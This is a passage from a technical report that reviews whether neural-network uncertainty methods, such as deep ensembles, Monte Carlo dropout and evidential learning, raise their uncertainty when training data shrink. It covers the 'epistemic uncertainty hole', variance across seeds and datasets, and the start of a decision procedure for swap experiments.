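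On this small task, temperature scaling and the Laplace approximation, which fits a bell curve around the trained weights, both had lower calibration error than ordinary fine-tuning. The method in *Bayesian-LoRA* had even lower calibration error and the highest accuracy. But the accuracy of variational inference with independent weights fell to near chance. A model that guesses between two answers and reports 50% confidence is well calibrated but useless, so any comparison on small data needs to include accuracy.

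Neither *Bayesian-LoRA*'s method nor *C-LoRA*'s is clearly better calibrated. *Bayesian-LoRA* compares them on six tasks, and its own method had the lower calibration error on two and *C-LoRA*'s on four. The errors ranged from 1.6% to 9.2%, so the task mattered more than the choice between these methods.

### Results by method

In the table, a method "responded" if its average uncertainty on ordinary test inputs was higher with smaller training sets. A method could respond and still be poorly calibrated. The table leaves out the experiments by Raina and Schmah and by Ulmer and colleagues, which measured how useful the uncertainty was, not whether it rose. It also leaves out the LoRA papers, which compared different tasks.

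| Method | Result | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | Mixed | Epistemic uncertainty rose on Make3D and CamVid, and total uncertainty rose on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. On synthetic data, uncertainty rose or stayed constant. Fellaji and colleagues found violations. |
| Deep ensemble | Mixed | Total uncertainty rose on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with some of the best calibration in that series. On synthetic data, uncertainty rose or stayed constant. Fellaji and colleagues found violations. |
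| Ensemble of fine-tuned text models, adjusted with two constants | Responded | Epistemic uncertainty was higher with a tenth of the data on six of six tasks with 50 models, and on five of six with five models. |
| Conflictual deep ensemble | Mixed | Uncertainty rose or stayed constant on synthetic data. |
| Variational inference with Flipout | Responded | Total uncertainty rose on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, without a prior and with random weights only in the output layer. |
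| DropConnect | Responded | Total uncertainty rose on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. |
| DUQ | Mixed | Confidence was low on small training sets, but entropy peaked at about 50 images per class and calibration was erratic. |
| Gradient-based uncertainty | Mixed | Confidence fell with less data, but calibration was poor even on training images below 250 per class. |
| Evidential deep learning | Did not respond | Uncertainty fell as the synthetic training set shrank. |
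| Gaussian process classifier | Responded | Uncertainty rose on synthetic data and was also high far from the training points. |
| Dirichlet process mixture model | Responded | Uncertainty rose on ordinary synthetic test points but behaved inconsistently far from the training points. |

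## When estimated uncertainty moves the wrong way

Epistemic uncertainty should rise as training data become scarce, but some neural networks' estimates of it are lower after training on a few hundred images than after training on a thousand. Fellaji and Pennerath call this region of low estimates the "epistemic uncertainty hole". Other researchers have found similar reversals on other tasks. Most of the experiments below train on subsamples of different sizes, a few vary the size of the network instead, and none swap the training and test sets.

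### The epistemic uncertainty hole

Fellaji and Pennerath trained ten ResNet18 networks, a common convolutional design, on CIFAR-10 subsets of different sizes and tested the ensemble on the usual test set. With 1,000 training images or more, mutual information fell as the training set grew, as it should, but with fewer than 1,000 it rose as the training set grew.

Mutual information was also less informative when the ensemble was trained on the small subsets. After training on many images, the ensemble had clearly higher mutual information on the test images it got wrong than on the ones it got right. After training on few images, the values were about the same for both groups and varied little from image to image, so a user could not have picked out the errors with them.

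The next experiments varied network size as well as training set size, using multilayer perceptrons, which have only fully connected layers. The uncertainty estimates came from either an ensemble of ten networks or Monte Carlo dropout with 30 passes. A large network can fit a small dataset in many different ways, so large networks trained on few images should have had the highest epistemic uncertainty. On CIFAR-10, both methods gave them low values instead. Uncertainty peaked at a larger training size for larger networks. Accuracy did not reveal the problem, because the larger networks were slightly more accurate than the smaller ones at each training size.

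The hole also affected the detection of unfamiliar images. Fellaji and Pennerath used mutual information to separate CIFAR-10 test images from photographs of house numbers. For large networks with few training images, the area under the ROC curve fell below 0.5, so the networks were usually more certain about a house number than about a CIFAR-10 image. The area also fell below 0.5 for small networks with many training images, but the hole does not explain that result.

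On MNIST, mutual information fell as training data increased, for every network size and both methods. A method could therefore pass a swap test on MNIST and still fail on harder images. A CIFAR-10 swap might also miss the failure, because it compares training on 10,000 images with training on 50,000, and the ResNet18 ensemble behaved correctly at both sizes. Detecting the failure would require training on a series of subsets, including some with far fewer than 1,000 images.

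### Two principles and how often methods follow them

In a companion paper, Fellaji and colleagues set out two principles. The data-related principle is that epistemic uncertainty must not increase when the training set grows. The model-related principle is that epistemic uncertainty must not decrease when the model grows, provided the larger model includes the smaller one as a special case.

Bayesian linear regression satisfies both, since its average epistemic variance rises with the number of inputs and falls with the number of training examples.

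For neural networks, the model-related principle is harder to defend. Fellaji and colleagues can show that mutual information satisfies it only on average over many smaller models, and they say this average is hard to interpret. A swap keeps the network fixed, so only the data-related principle applies directly. Network size still matters because it affects where the peak lies.

They tested both principles with multilayer perceptrons of five sizes on nested subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (images of house numbers). For CIFAR-10, the inputs were features from a pretrained network instead of raw pixels. The table shows how often mutual information moved in the right direction from one training set size or network size to the next.

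| Method | More data: MNIST | More data: SVHN | More data: CIFAR-10 | Larger network: MNIST | Larger network: SVHN | Larger network: CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 100% | 92% | 77% | 0% | 0% | 12% |
| Monte Carlo dropout with label smoothing | 78% | 55% | 38% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Evidential deep learning | 92% | 88% | 92% | 6% | 15% | 6% |
| Deep ensemble | 100% | 88% | 42% | 0% | 17% | 15% |
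| Conflictual deep ensemble | 100% | 97% | 98% | 96% | 98% | 100% |

The deep ensemble scored 100% for more data on MNIST but only 42% on CIFAR-10. The 42% doesn't show that its uncertainty usually rose by much as data were added, because the percentages ignore the size of each change and a flat curve with random fluctuations would score about 50%. Chance can't explain the scores near 0% for larger networks. Evidential deep learning did well with more data here, but its uncertainty rose as the training set grew in the synthetic experiment by Grefsrud and colleagues, so one dataset is not enough to judge a method.

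### A peak in simulations of atoms

In *Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Models in Atomistic Simulations*, Fonea, Peles and colleagues (2025) found that uncertainty was highest at an intermediate training size in a regression task. Their networks predicted the forces on atoms in a block of sodium. The training data came from quantum simulations at 300 and 2,000 kelvin, with about 1,000 snapshots of 27 atoms at each temperature.

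About 500 ensembles were trained on different numbers of snapshots. Each ensemble had 25 networks, each trained on a random 80% of the available snapshots. The measure of uncertainty was the standard deviation of the 25 predictions, divided by the average size of the predicted forces. The number of training epochs was the same for every training set size.

At 300 kelvin, the error dropped sharply between 50 and 100 snapshots. At 2,000 kelvin, where the forces are larger, it dropped between 200 and 400. At both temperatures, the uncertainty jumped when the error began to fall and came down again once the error had leveled off.

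Fonea and colleagues suggest that the networks do not all learn the task at the same training size. Suppose a share $q$ of them has learned it, and that their prediction differs by $\Delta$ from that of the networks that have not. If the networks within each group agree, the standard deviation is

$$\Delta\sqrt{q(1-q)}.$$

This is zero when no network has learned the task, $0.5\,\Delta$ when half have, and zero again when all have. If one of the 25 fails, it is still about $0.2\,\Delta$. That is consistent with two isolated peaks, at 595 and 685 snapshots, which the paper attributes to a single network that had not converged.

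The paper proposes that all ensembles show such a peak wherever the error drops suddenly. That seems too strong, because the formula assumes that the networks agree before they learn, for example by all predicting forces close to the average. If they instead memorise a tiny training set in different ways, they could disagree most at the smallest training set size, and there would be no peak.

A swap has only two training sizes, so it can miss a peak in uncertainty between them. The uncertainty could be the same at both sizes, or lower at the smaller one, even though it changes a lot in between.

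### Retraining on 1% to 100% of the data

De Jong and colleagues retrained networks on 1%, 5%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of each of four datasets: CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST, a small table of wine measurements, and brain signals recorded from nine people as they imagined one of four movements. They used more epochs for smaller subsets so that those networks still made enough updates.

To judge the uncertainty estimates, they calculated how each one correlated with the error rate across the training sizes. Ideally, the correlation is near 1 for epistemic uncertainty and near 0 for aleatoric. The table gives the results for the usual entropy formula, with the epistemic correlation first and the aleatoric second.

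| Method | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | Wine | Brain signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.99 / −0.88 | 1.00 / −0.73 | 0.73 / −0.88 | 0.79 / −0.92 |
| DropConnect | 0.92 / −0.73 | 0.94 / 0.42 | 0.68 / −0.60 | −0.89 / −0.25 |
| Flipout | 0.90 / 0.13 | 0.99 / −0.95 | 1.00 / 0.12 | 0.88 / −0.92 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.96 / −0.90 | 1.00 / −0.76 | 0.93 / −0.84 | 0.98 / −0.97 |

The epistemic estimates usually moved in the right direction, except for DropConnect on brain signals, where uncertainty tended to be lower when the error was higher. But correlation doesn't measure the size of the change, so an estimate that barely moves can still have a correlation close to 1.

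Most of the aleatoric correlations are strongly negative, so the estimates rose as the training set grew and the error fell, even though the data had not become noisier. This is probably because networks that have memorised a small training set are overconfident, which lowers the entropy of each prediction. With more data, the networks learn that some examples are ambiguous. On brain signals, the aleatoric estimate was lower for very small training sets, although the networks were hardly better than guessing and should have been close to maximally uncertain.

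The result also depends on the formula used to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. De Jong and colleagues also tried applying Kendall and Gal's variance formula for regression to the logits. This lowered the epistemic correlation for deep ensembles on CIFAR-10 from 0.96 to 0.11. For Monte Carlo dropout, the correlation with this formula was 0.13 on CIFAR-10 and −0.87 on brain signals. A researcher who used only this formula could have blamed the ensemble for a low correlation that came mostly from the formula.

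A larger experiment on ImageNet used three networks trained from scratch. With the entropy formula, the epistemic correlation was about 0.97, but the aleatoric estimate also followed the amount of data closely. The smallest training set was a quarter of ImageNet, or more than 250,000 images, so the high epistemic correlation doesn't show what happens when data are scarce.

### Do the networks agree because they are too similar?

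*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* notes that the members of a deep ensemble differ only in their random seeds. They may therefore agree even where the data don't determine the answer.

This could explain why epistemic uncertainty is low in general, but not why it rises when images are added, because what the members have in common doesn't change with training size. The sodium experiment also suggests that this isn't the full explanation, since each network trained on a different random sample and the uncertainty was still low at the smallest training sizes.

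Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, offers a more specific explanation for large networks. A wide layer sums the outputs of many units, which may act like averaging many small networks. An ensemble of wide networks would then resemble an ensemble of ensembles, and the averages of the inner ensembles would differ less from one another than single small networks do.

The trick coin from the start of the report shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose each small network predicts either heads or tails with certainty, with equal probability. We then form many groups of these networks and treat each group's average as a single prediction.

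| Networks per group | Mutual information between groups (bits) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.08 |

The small networks disagree as much as before, but averaging within the groups hides this disagreement. Kirsch confirmed this with 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Their mutual information on images of house numbers fell as he put more networks into each group.

Kirsch also repeated the MNIST experiment with perceptrons of different widths. Mutual information fell as the networks got wider, while accuracy stayed about the same. He then extracted ten smaller networks from a single wide one by switching off different sets of its weights, and their disagreement came close to that of a separately trained ensemble. This is consistent with averaging inside the wide network, but it is weak evidence because the procedure was designed to choose sets of weights that differed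 from each other. Kirsch says the result doesn't prove the explanation.

Averaging inside the network could explain why nearly every method in the table violated the model-related principle. It doesn't by itself explain why uncertainty rises in a network of fixed size when the training set grows from, say, 200 to 1,000 images.

### Are the networks all vague?

Networks can also agree because none of them has a strong opinion. The entropy formula then counts nearly all of the doubt as aleatoric. For $C$ classes, total uncertainty can't exceed $\log_2 C$, so

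$$\text{mutual information} \;\le\; \log_2 C - \text{aleatoric uncertainty}.$$

With ten classes, an average entropy of 3.2 bits leaves no more than 0.12 bits for mutual information, whatever the true epistemic uncertainty is.

The next example has two networks and two classes, and gives each network's probabilities for one test image at three training sizes.

| Training set | Network A | Network B | Total (bits) | Aleatoric (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
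|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very small | 55 / 45 | 45 / 55 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Medium | 95 / 5 | 40 / 60 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| Large | 99 / 1 | 97 / 3 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.004 |

Total uncertainty falls as the training set grows, as it should, but mutual information peaks at an intermediate size. At the smallest size, the networks can predict almost nothing about the image, and the formula attributes this uncertainty to noise in the image.

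Several results fit this explanation. On small CIFAR-10 subsets, the ResNet18 ensemble had similar mutual information for nearly all images, as expected if every prediction were close to uniform. Label smoothing, which pushes all networks towards the same uniform prediction, gave the lowest scores for more data in the table of the two principles. Fellaji and colleagues also attribute the hole to a lack of variety among the predictions when data are scarce, and they trace this to the prior, or to the penalty in the training loss that acts as the prior.

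Weight decay is one such penalty, but it can't be the only cause. When Fellaji and colleagues removed it, the average mutual information of the CIFAR-10 ensemble rose from 0.10 to 0.16, and the ensemble still violated both principles.

Vague predictions don't fully explain the hole either. The sodium experiment measured uncertainty as a plain standard deviation, with no aleatoric part to subtract, and it still peaked at an intermediate size. The entropy formula can therefore deepen a hole but isn't necessary to produce one.

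### Have the networks finished learning?

Undertraining would explain why the networks are vague. The perceptrons in the hole experiments trained for 100 epochs on MNIST and 200 on CIFAR-10, whatever the size of the subset, so those trained on few images made far fewer updates. The networks in the sodium experiment also trained for a fixed number of epochs, and Fonea and colleagues note that with more epochs, the networks could generally learn from fewer snapshots, up to a limit.

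The results from de Jong and colleagues support this explanation. With scaled epochs, the epistemic estimate of a deep ensemble on CIFAR-10 correlated at 0.96 with the error, even though the smallest subset had only 500 images. A correlation that high makes a deep hole unlikely. But they used a smaller network than ResNet18, and only one of their training sizes was below 1,000, so they would not have seen a reversal among still smaller subsets.

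Undertraining could still explain the hole, even though training on MNIST for a fixed number of epochs produced none. Digits are easier to learn than photographs, so a few updates may have been enough.

The companion paper's evidence is also less clear than it seems. Its networks trained for up to 700 epochs on CIFAR-10, and the ensemble still violated the data-related principle. However, Fellaji and colleagues kept the version of each network with the lowest validation loss. Overconfidence raises that loss, so this choice could favour an early version whose predictions were still uncertain. The validation set also had about 10,000 images at every training size, even when the training set had only 200. Someone with so little training data would not have that many images for validation.

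Undertraining is the most plausible cause of the hole on small subsets, because it leaves all the networks' predictions vague. Averaging in wide layers may also contribute. A direct test would be to train the ResNet18 ensemble on 100 to 1,000 images with as many updates as on the full dataset, and to record the average entropy of its members. If the hole disappeared, undertraining would be the main cause. If it remained and the average entropy was low, the networks' predictions would be both confident and similar, and the ensemble method would be the cause.

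### The conflictual loss

Fellaji and colleagues try to restore disagreement directly. They assign each network in the ensemble a favourite class $c$ and train it to minimise

$$L_c(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\big[\ln p(y \mid x,\theta) + \lambda \ln p(c \mid x,\theta)\big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $\lambda$ is 0.05. This has the same effect as adding one false example of the favourite class for every 20 real examples. Every class needs at least one network, so the ensemble has ten networks for ten digits.

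For an image of a 7, the network that favours 4 reaches its lowest loss when it assigns a probability of $1/1.05$, or 95.2%, to 7 and the remaining 4.8% to 4. The network that favours 9 would assign the 4.8% to 9 instead.

The false examples increase in proportion to the real ones, so this disagreement never disappears. If all ten networks fit an image perfectly, mutual information is still about 0.14 bits and the average confidence is 95.7%. On an easy task like MNIST, where accuracy can reach 99%, the ensemble will therefore be slightly underconfident. The table compares this ensemble with an ordinary ensemble of ten networks. All columns except the last show averages over all training-set and network sizes, and each cell lists the ordinary ensemble's value first.

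| Dataset | Accuracy | Static calibration error | Area for unfamiliar images | Area for errors | Training time (GPU hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 93.5% / 93.9% | 0.008 / 0.012 | 0.88 / 0.86 | 0.93 / 0.93 | 111 / 117 |
| SVHN | 69.0% / 69.3% | 0.035 / 0.016 | 0.77 / 0.78 | 0.83 / 0.78 | 68 / 76 |
| CIFAR-10 | 61.6% / 61.8% | 0.044 / 0.019 | 0.69 / 0.74 | 0.75 / 0.74 | 24 / 26 |

The conflictual loss halved the calibration error on SVHN and CIFAR-10 without reducing accuracy, but it made the ensemble worse at separating errors from correct answers on SVHN. Training took 5% to 12% longer than for an ordinary ensemble of the same size. The main drawback is that more classes require more networks. CIFAR-100 would need at least 100 and ImageNet 1,000.

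It is unclear why the method works so well. The loss alone should produce very little disagreement between networks that have learned nothing. If a network made no use of the image, its best prediction for ten equally common classes would be 14.3% for its favoured class and 9.5% for each of the others. The mutual information of ten such networks would be only 0.013 bits. The measured averages were far higher, so something must amplify these small differences in probability. Fellaji and colleagues suspect that larger networks do so, which would also explain the good results on the model-related principle, but they have not tested this.

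The later test by Grefsrud and colleagues was less favourable to the conflictual loss. The ordinary ensemble showed no reversal on ordinary synthetic test points, so the loss had nothing to correct there. Far from the training points, the conflictual ensemble was as certain as the ordinary one, so the networks evidently lost their small preferences where they extrapolated.

### What a failed swap can mean

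If mutual information stays flat or falls after a swap even though the error rate has clearly risen, the problem may be the training, the way uncertainty is divided into two kinds, or the method itself.

| What the networks trained on the small part do | Likely fault | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| They misclassify many of their own training images | Training | More updates |
| They fit their training images, and confidence on test images falls about as much as accuracy | Split | Total entropy or confidence instead of mutual information |
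| They fit their training images, stay confident and make the same errors | Method | A different uncertainty method |

Undertraining is the first thing to check for, because it can make any method look bad. If mutual information rises when the same networks train for longer, the original result is weak evidence about the effect of scarce data. Accuracy on the training images is an imperfect check, since a network can classify them all correctly and still make uncertain predictions on new images, for example because of label smoothing or early stopping. It therefore helps to measure the average entropy on the test images at several points during training.

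If the fault lies in how the total uncertainty is split into epistemic and aleatoric parts, the harm depends on how the user acts on it. Someone who checks the least confident answers by hand can still rely on the total, but someone who treats the two kinds differently needs the split to be right. De Jong and colleagues give the example of a classifier that is unsure about a picture. If the object is clearly visible but unfamiliar, the uncertainty is epistemic, and a person may be able to identify it. If the object is hidden, the uncertainty is aleatoric, and the best response is to take another picture. A classifier that reports epistemic uncertainty as aleatoric would lead the user to photograph the unfamiliar object again and learn nothing new.

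A wrong estimate of epistemic uncertainty also affects which new examples get labeled. Fellaji and colleagues describe a system that requests a label from an expert only when epistemic uncertainty is above a threshold. If the estimate is too low at the start, the system discards images that it should have learned from. It might request labels for the same images later, when it has more data and should need the labels less.

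The method is probably at fault only when the networks have learned their training images and make the same confident mistakes on the test images. More updates would probably make this worse. A conflictual ensemble is one alternative if there are few classes, but its mutual information never reaches zero, so it must be compared with its own value on the large part.

Training on one more dataset size, between the two used in the swap, can reveal a peak in mutual information. For MNIST, this could be a random subset of 25,000 images from the large part. If mutual information is higher there than at both 10,000 and 60,000, the small-part networks have too little data to reach a peak like the one in the sodium simulations. Uneven learning is then a more likely explanation than a method that ignores the amount of data.

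## Repeating the experiment and reaching a verdict

Chance can also make a swap look like a success or a failure. A swap produces only one small training set, and another 10,000 digits, or another random start on the same digits, might have given a different result.

Suppose a result, such as the rise in mean mutual information, has a standard deviation of $\sigma_d$ between training sets and $\sigma_s$ between seeds. A seed is the number that fixes the random start and the order of the images. With $D$ training sets, $S$ seeds on each and $n$ test images, the variance of the average result is about

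$$\frac{\sigma_d^2}{D} + \frac{\sigma_s^2}{DS} + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{n},$$

where $\sigma_t$ is the standard deviation between test images. The large test set of a swap shrinks only the last term. The table shows what 20 training runs achieve if $\sigma_d$ and $\sigma_s$ are both 0.01 bits and the test set is so large that the last term hardly matters.

| Training sets | Seeds on each | Standard error (bits) |
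|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.0102 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.0055 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.0039 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.0032 |

New training sets are therefore a better use of computing time than new seeds. Using two seeds per set reduces precision only slightly and makes it possible to estimate how much of the variation comes from the training set and how much from the seed. For a deep ensemble, each run in the table is a whole ensemble.

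In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) measured these sources on five tasks with images, text and proteins. For each source, they retrained the model 200 times while holding everything else fixed. They didn't swap any sets or vary the training size. Resampling the data changed the measured performance most, and the random start generally caused less than half as much variance. However, they resampled training and test examples together, and on the classification tasks the limited test set alone would produce about the same spread. A larger test set would reduce that part of the spread.

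They also checked how precise an estimate 100 repetitions give. Changing only the random start gave no more precision than two fully independent runs, even on the task where it worked best. Changing everything except the tuned settings gave as much precision as 2 to 100 independent runs, depending on the task. This second approach took 21 hours of computing, compared with 1,070 hours for tuning the settings anew each time.

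For MNIST, the extra training sets can come from the large part. Removing the third set leaves about 48,000 images there, enough for four separate sets of 10,000. The official small part is a fifth. There is still only one large training set, but its size should make its results vary less from draw to draw.

### How much of the variation an ensemble captures

All members of a deep ensemble train on the same data, so their disagreement can't show how much the predictions would change with a different training set. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* estimates this missing variation by resampling the full training set, giving its examples random weights, and training an ensemble on each resampled version. It doesn't compare different training set sizes.

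Let $p_{b,s}$ be the prediction of the network with resampled dataset $b$ and seed $s$. The mutual information across all the networks splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{H\big(\mathbb{E}_{b,s}[p_{b,s}]\big) - \mathbb{E}_b\big[H(\mathbb{E}_s[p_{b,s}])\big]}_{\text{data}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_b\big[H(\mathbb{E}_s[p_{b,s}]) - \mathbb{E}_s[H(p_{b,s})]\big]}_{\text{seeds}}.$$

The data part measures how much the ensembles differ from one another, and the seed part measures how much the networks differ within each ensemble. An ordinary deep ensemble estimates only the seed part, using the original dataset. In the table, the first two ratios are slopes of lines fitted across test inputs. The last column is calculated from these ratios, which for CIFAR-10 gives $0.94/(1+0.21)$, or 78%.

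| Dataset | Training examples | Data part / seed part | Ordinary ensemble / seed part | Ordinary ensemble / both parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 0.21 | 0.94 | 78% |
| ImageNet | 1.28 million | 0.50 | 0.91 | 61% |
| AG News (news articles) | 120,000 | 0.42 | 0.88 | 62% |
| ISIC (photographs of skin lesions) | 900 | 0.55 | 0.83 | 54% |

An ordinary ensemble therefore captured between about half and four fifths of the total. The share was lowest for the smallest dataset, but that dataset also had a different task, and its networks used features from a pretrained model. If scarcity did lower the share from 78% to 54%, someone using an ordinary ensemble would see a sixfold rise in the total as a fourfold rise. The paper's proof that the total approximates the Bayesian mutual information holds only for large samples, so it gives less support for the approximation when a swap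 makes training data scarce.

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, found a larger shortfall on a small regression problem. They generated 20 datasets at each training size and trained ten networks on each dataset. They used the variance of all 200 predictions as a reference for what an uncertainty method should output. The table compares this reference with the epistemic variance from several methods, averaged over the test inputs.

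| Method | 100 examples | 500 examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference (new data and new seeds) | 0.041 | 0.013 | 3.2 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.004 | 1.8 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.009 | 0.008 | 1.1 |
| Variational inference | 0.079 | 0.009 | 8.8 |
| Sparse Gaussian process | 0.008 | 0.008 | 1.0 |
| Evidential deep learning | 0.003 | 0.013 | 0.2 |

The deep ensemble's variance rose with the smaller training set, but by less than the reference variance did, and it was too low at both sizes. The ensemble leaves out the variance caused by the data, but that can't be the only reason, because seeds caused more of the reference variance than data did at almost every test point. The uncertainty from evidential deep learning again fell when it should have risen.

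Even the reference is incomplete. On the left of the input range, the true function changes too quickly for the networks to follow, and they all make similar errors. These errors don't appear in the variance, however many datasets and seeds one uses, so the verdict also has to consider the test errors.

### Rankings that depend on the draw

In their subsampling series, Zhan and colleagues drew 50 subsets at each of five sizes, from 30 to 500 training examples, as far as each dataset allowed. They evaluated every fitted model on the same 30% of the data. Besides Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles, they tested an ordinary network, variational inference, conformal prediction and SWAG. Conformal prediction sets the width of its intervals from the errors on a held-back part of the training set. SWAG fits a normal distribution to the network's weights from late in training.

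Their main score was the continuous ranked probability score. If $F(z)$ is the predicted probability that the outcome is at most $z$, and $y$ is the actual outcome, the score is

$$\int \big(F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{z \ge y\}\big)^2\,dz.$$

Lower is better. The score is near zero only if the prediction is both narrow and close to the outcome.

The table shows the probability that Monte Carlo dropout has a better average score than a deep ensemble. A value near 0 favours the ensemble.

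| Dataset | 30 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.014 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Energy (heating needs of buildings) | 0.98 | 1.000 | 0.94 | 0.019 | – |
| Concrete | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.945 |
| Kin8nm (movement of a robot arm) | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Yacht (resistance of hulls) | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.00 | – | – |

With 50 training examples, dropout did better on the synthetic data but an ensemble did better on the yacht data, so the choice of method would depend on which dataset was tested. On the energy data, the ranking of the two methods reversed between 100 and 200 examples. On the concrete data, it was unclear which method was better even after 50 draws of 200 examples.

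The probabilities come from a hierarchical model. Let $y_{m,i}$ be the score of method $m$ on draw $i$. The model assumes

$$y_{m,i} \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_m + \gamma_i,\ \sigma_m^2), \qquad \gamma_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma_\gamma^2), \qquad \mu_m \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_0, \tau^2).$$

$\mu_m$ is the method's true average score. All methods train on the same subset in each draw, so an unhelpful subset can worsen all their scores at once, and $\gamma_i$ accounts for this. Each method has its own $\sigma_m$ because some methods' scores vary more from draw to draw than others. The last assumption pulls the estimated averages slightly towards each other, most strongly for methods with few or noisy results. Fitting the model gives many plausible sets of averages, and the probability in the table is the share of these sets in which dropout's average is lower.

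A rough calculation comes close to the model's answer. On the synthetic data with 30 examples, dropout scored 0.240 on average and the ensemble 0.223, with standard deviations of 0.042 and 0.029. The standard error of the difference over 50 draws is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.042^2+0.029^2}{50}} \approx 0.0072.$$

The difference of 0.017 is about 2.4 standard errors in the ensemble's favour, which leaves dropout a probability of about 0.01.

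Fifty draws seem to be enough, since the estimated probabilities changed by less than 0.02 between 40 and 50 draws. Larger draws overlap, though, and two random subsets of 500 from the 840 available synthetic examples share about 300 on average. The scores therefore vary less than they would with new data, which makes the results for 500 examples look more certain than they should.

### The minimum detectable difference

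A probability of 1.000 describes the average over many draws. It doesn't mean that one new run of each method would show the same order. For that question, Zhan and colleagues calculate the minimum detectable difference, the smallest true difference that a new comparison would show in the right direction with 80% probability:

$$\text{MDD} = 0.84\,\sqrt{\text{Var}(\mu_A - \mu_B) + \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}.$$

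The factor 0.84 is the 80th percentile of the standard normal distribution. The first term under the root is the remaining uncertainty about the true difference, and the other two are each method's variation between runs.

On the synthetic data with 50 examples, dropout had a mean score of 0.192 and the ensemble 0.206, with standard deviations of 0.015 and 0.017. As an approximation, one can ignore the first term and use these standard deviations directly:

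$$0.84\,\sqrt{0.015^2 + 0.017^2} = 0.84 \times 0.0227 \approx 0.019.$$

The gap of 0.014 is smaller than this threshold, so a new single run of each method might well not show the difference. It would do so about 73% of the time, and the ensemble would come out ahead the rest of the time.

Zhan and colleagues' values are close to these. Their full model gives a threshold of 0.021, a gap of 0.015 and a 72% chance of detection. An appendix gives the factor as 1.28, which is the value for 90%, but the published figures fit 0.84.

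The same reasoning shows how many draws a comparison needs. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference between runs and $\Delta$ is the true difference, then

$$k = \Big(\frac{z\,s}{\Delta}\Big)^2$$

draws are enough, where $z$ depends on how sure one wants to be. With $s = 0.0227$ and $\Delta = 0.014$, the average over 8 draws has the right sign 95% of the time ($z = 1.64$). An 80% chance of a significant result in the usual 5% test takes about 21 draws ($z = 2.8$). In a swap, $\Delta$ is the change in one method's uncertainty between the two training sizes, and a few pilot runs give a first estimate of $s$.

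Bouthillier and colleagues recommend counting how often one method beats the other in paired runs. They accept a method as better if the confidence interval for its share of wins lies entirely above 50% and its upper end exceeds 75%. In simulations, this rule missed about 30% of the differences large enough to matter and gave false alarms about 5% of the time. Comparing single runs missed about 75% and gave false alarms about 10% of the time.

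### A better score can hide shrinking uncertainty

None of these rankings shows whether uncertainty rises when data are scarce. Zhan and colleagues also measured the width and coverage of 90% prediction intervals, which come closer to showing this. The table gives their averages over the 50 draws on the synthetic data.

| Method | Width, 500 examples | Width, 30 examples | Coverage, 500 examples | Coverage, 30 examples |
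|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.44 | 0.64 | 56% | 60% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.78 | 0.64 | 84% | 60% |
| Variational inference | 0.67 | 0.47 | 77% | 50% |
| Conformal prediction | 0.99 | 2.21 | 87% | 92% |

Dropout and variational inference gave narrower intervals with 30 examples than with 500, even though their predictions were worse with 30. Dropout still had the best score of all six methods with 50 or more examples. The ensemble's intervals widened by almost half with 30 examples, and its coverage stayed about the same. It was badly overconfident at both sizes, so the overconfidence did not come from scarce data. Only conformal prediction widened its intervals enough to keep coverage near 90%, but it scored worse than dropout, variational inference and the ensemble.

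The widths include both noise and epistemic uncertainty, so a fall in the dropout network's noise estimate may have hidden a rise in its epistemic uncertainty.

### Choosing a reference method

A reference method whose uncertainty is known to rise when training data is scarce helps to show whether a swap produced any extra uncertainty to detect. If the reference method's uncertainty is clearly higher after training on the smaller set and the tested method's isn't, the tested method failed to detect the increase.

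A Gaussian process suits a small problem, and it responded well in the synthetic classification test by Grefsrud and colleagues. An exact Gaussian process needs an entry for every pair of training examples, so 1,000 rows require a million entries and 60,000 images require 3.6 billion. Larger problems require an approximation, and the sparse Gaussian process that Jiménez and colleagues used gave the same variance with 100 examples as with 500. The reference therefore has to be tested on the problem at hand before anyone relies on it.

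The alternative is to train the tested network on several separate training sets of each size and measure how much its predictions vary, as Jiménez and colleagues did. They also did this with real data, splitting 1.2 million New York taxi trip records into 100 separate subsets and training five networks on each. This reference works for any model and can show whether a method is reliable, but someone who has only the small training set can't use it because it requires much more data.

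### A decision procedure

1. **Write down the expected result before training.** For calibration, set a tolerance for how much the calibration gap may grow. For mutual information, state the smallest rise that would count as a response. The reference method on a pilot problem can suggest a value. Deciding this afterwards makes it easy to pick whichever measure gives the desired answer.
2. **Run the reference method** at both training sizes.
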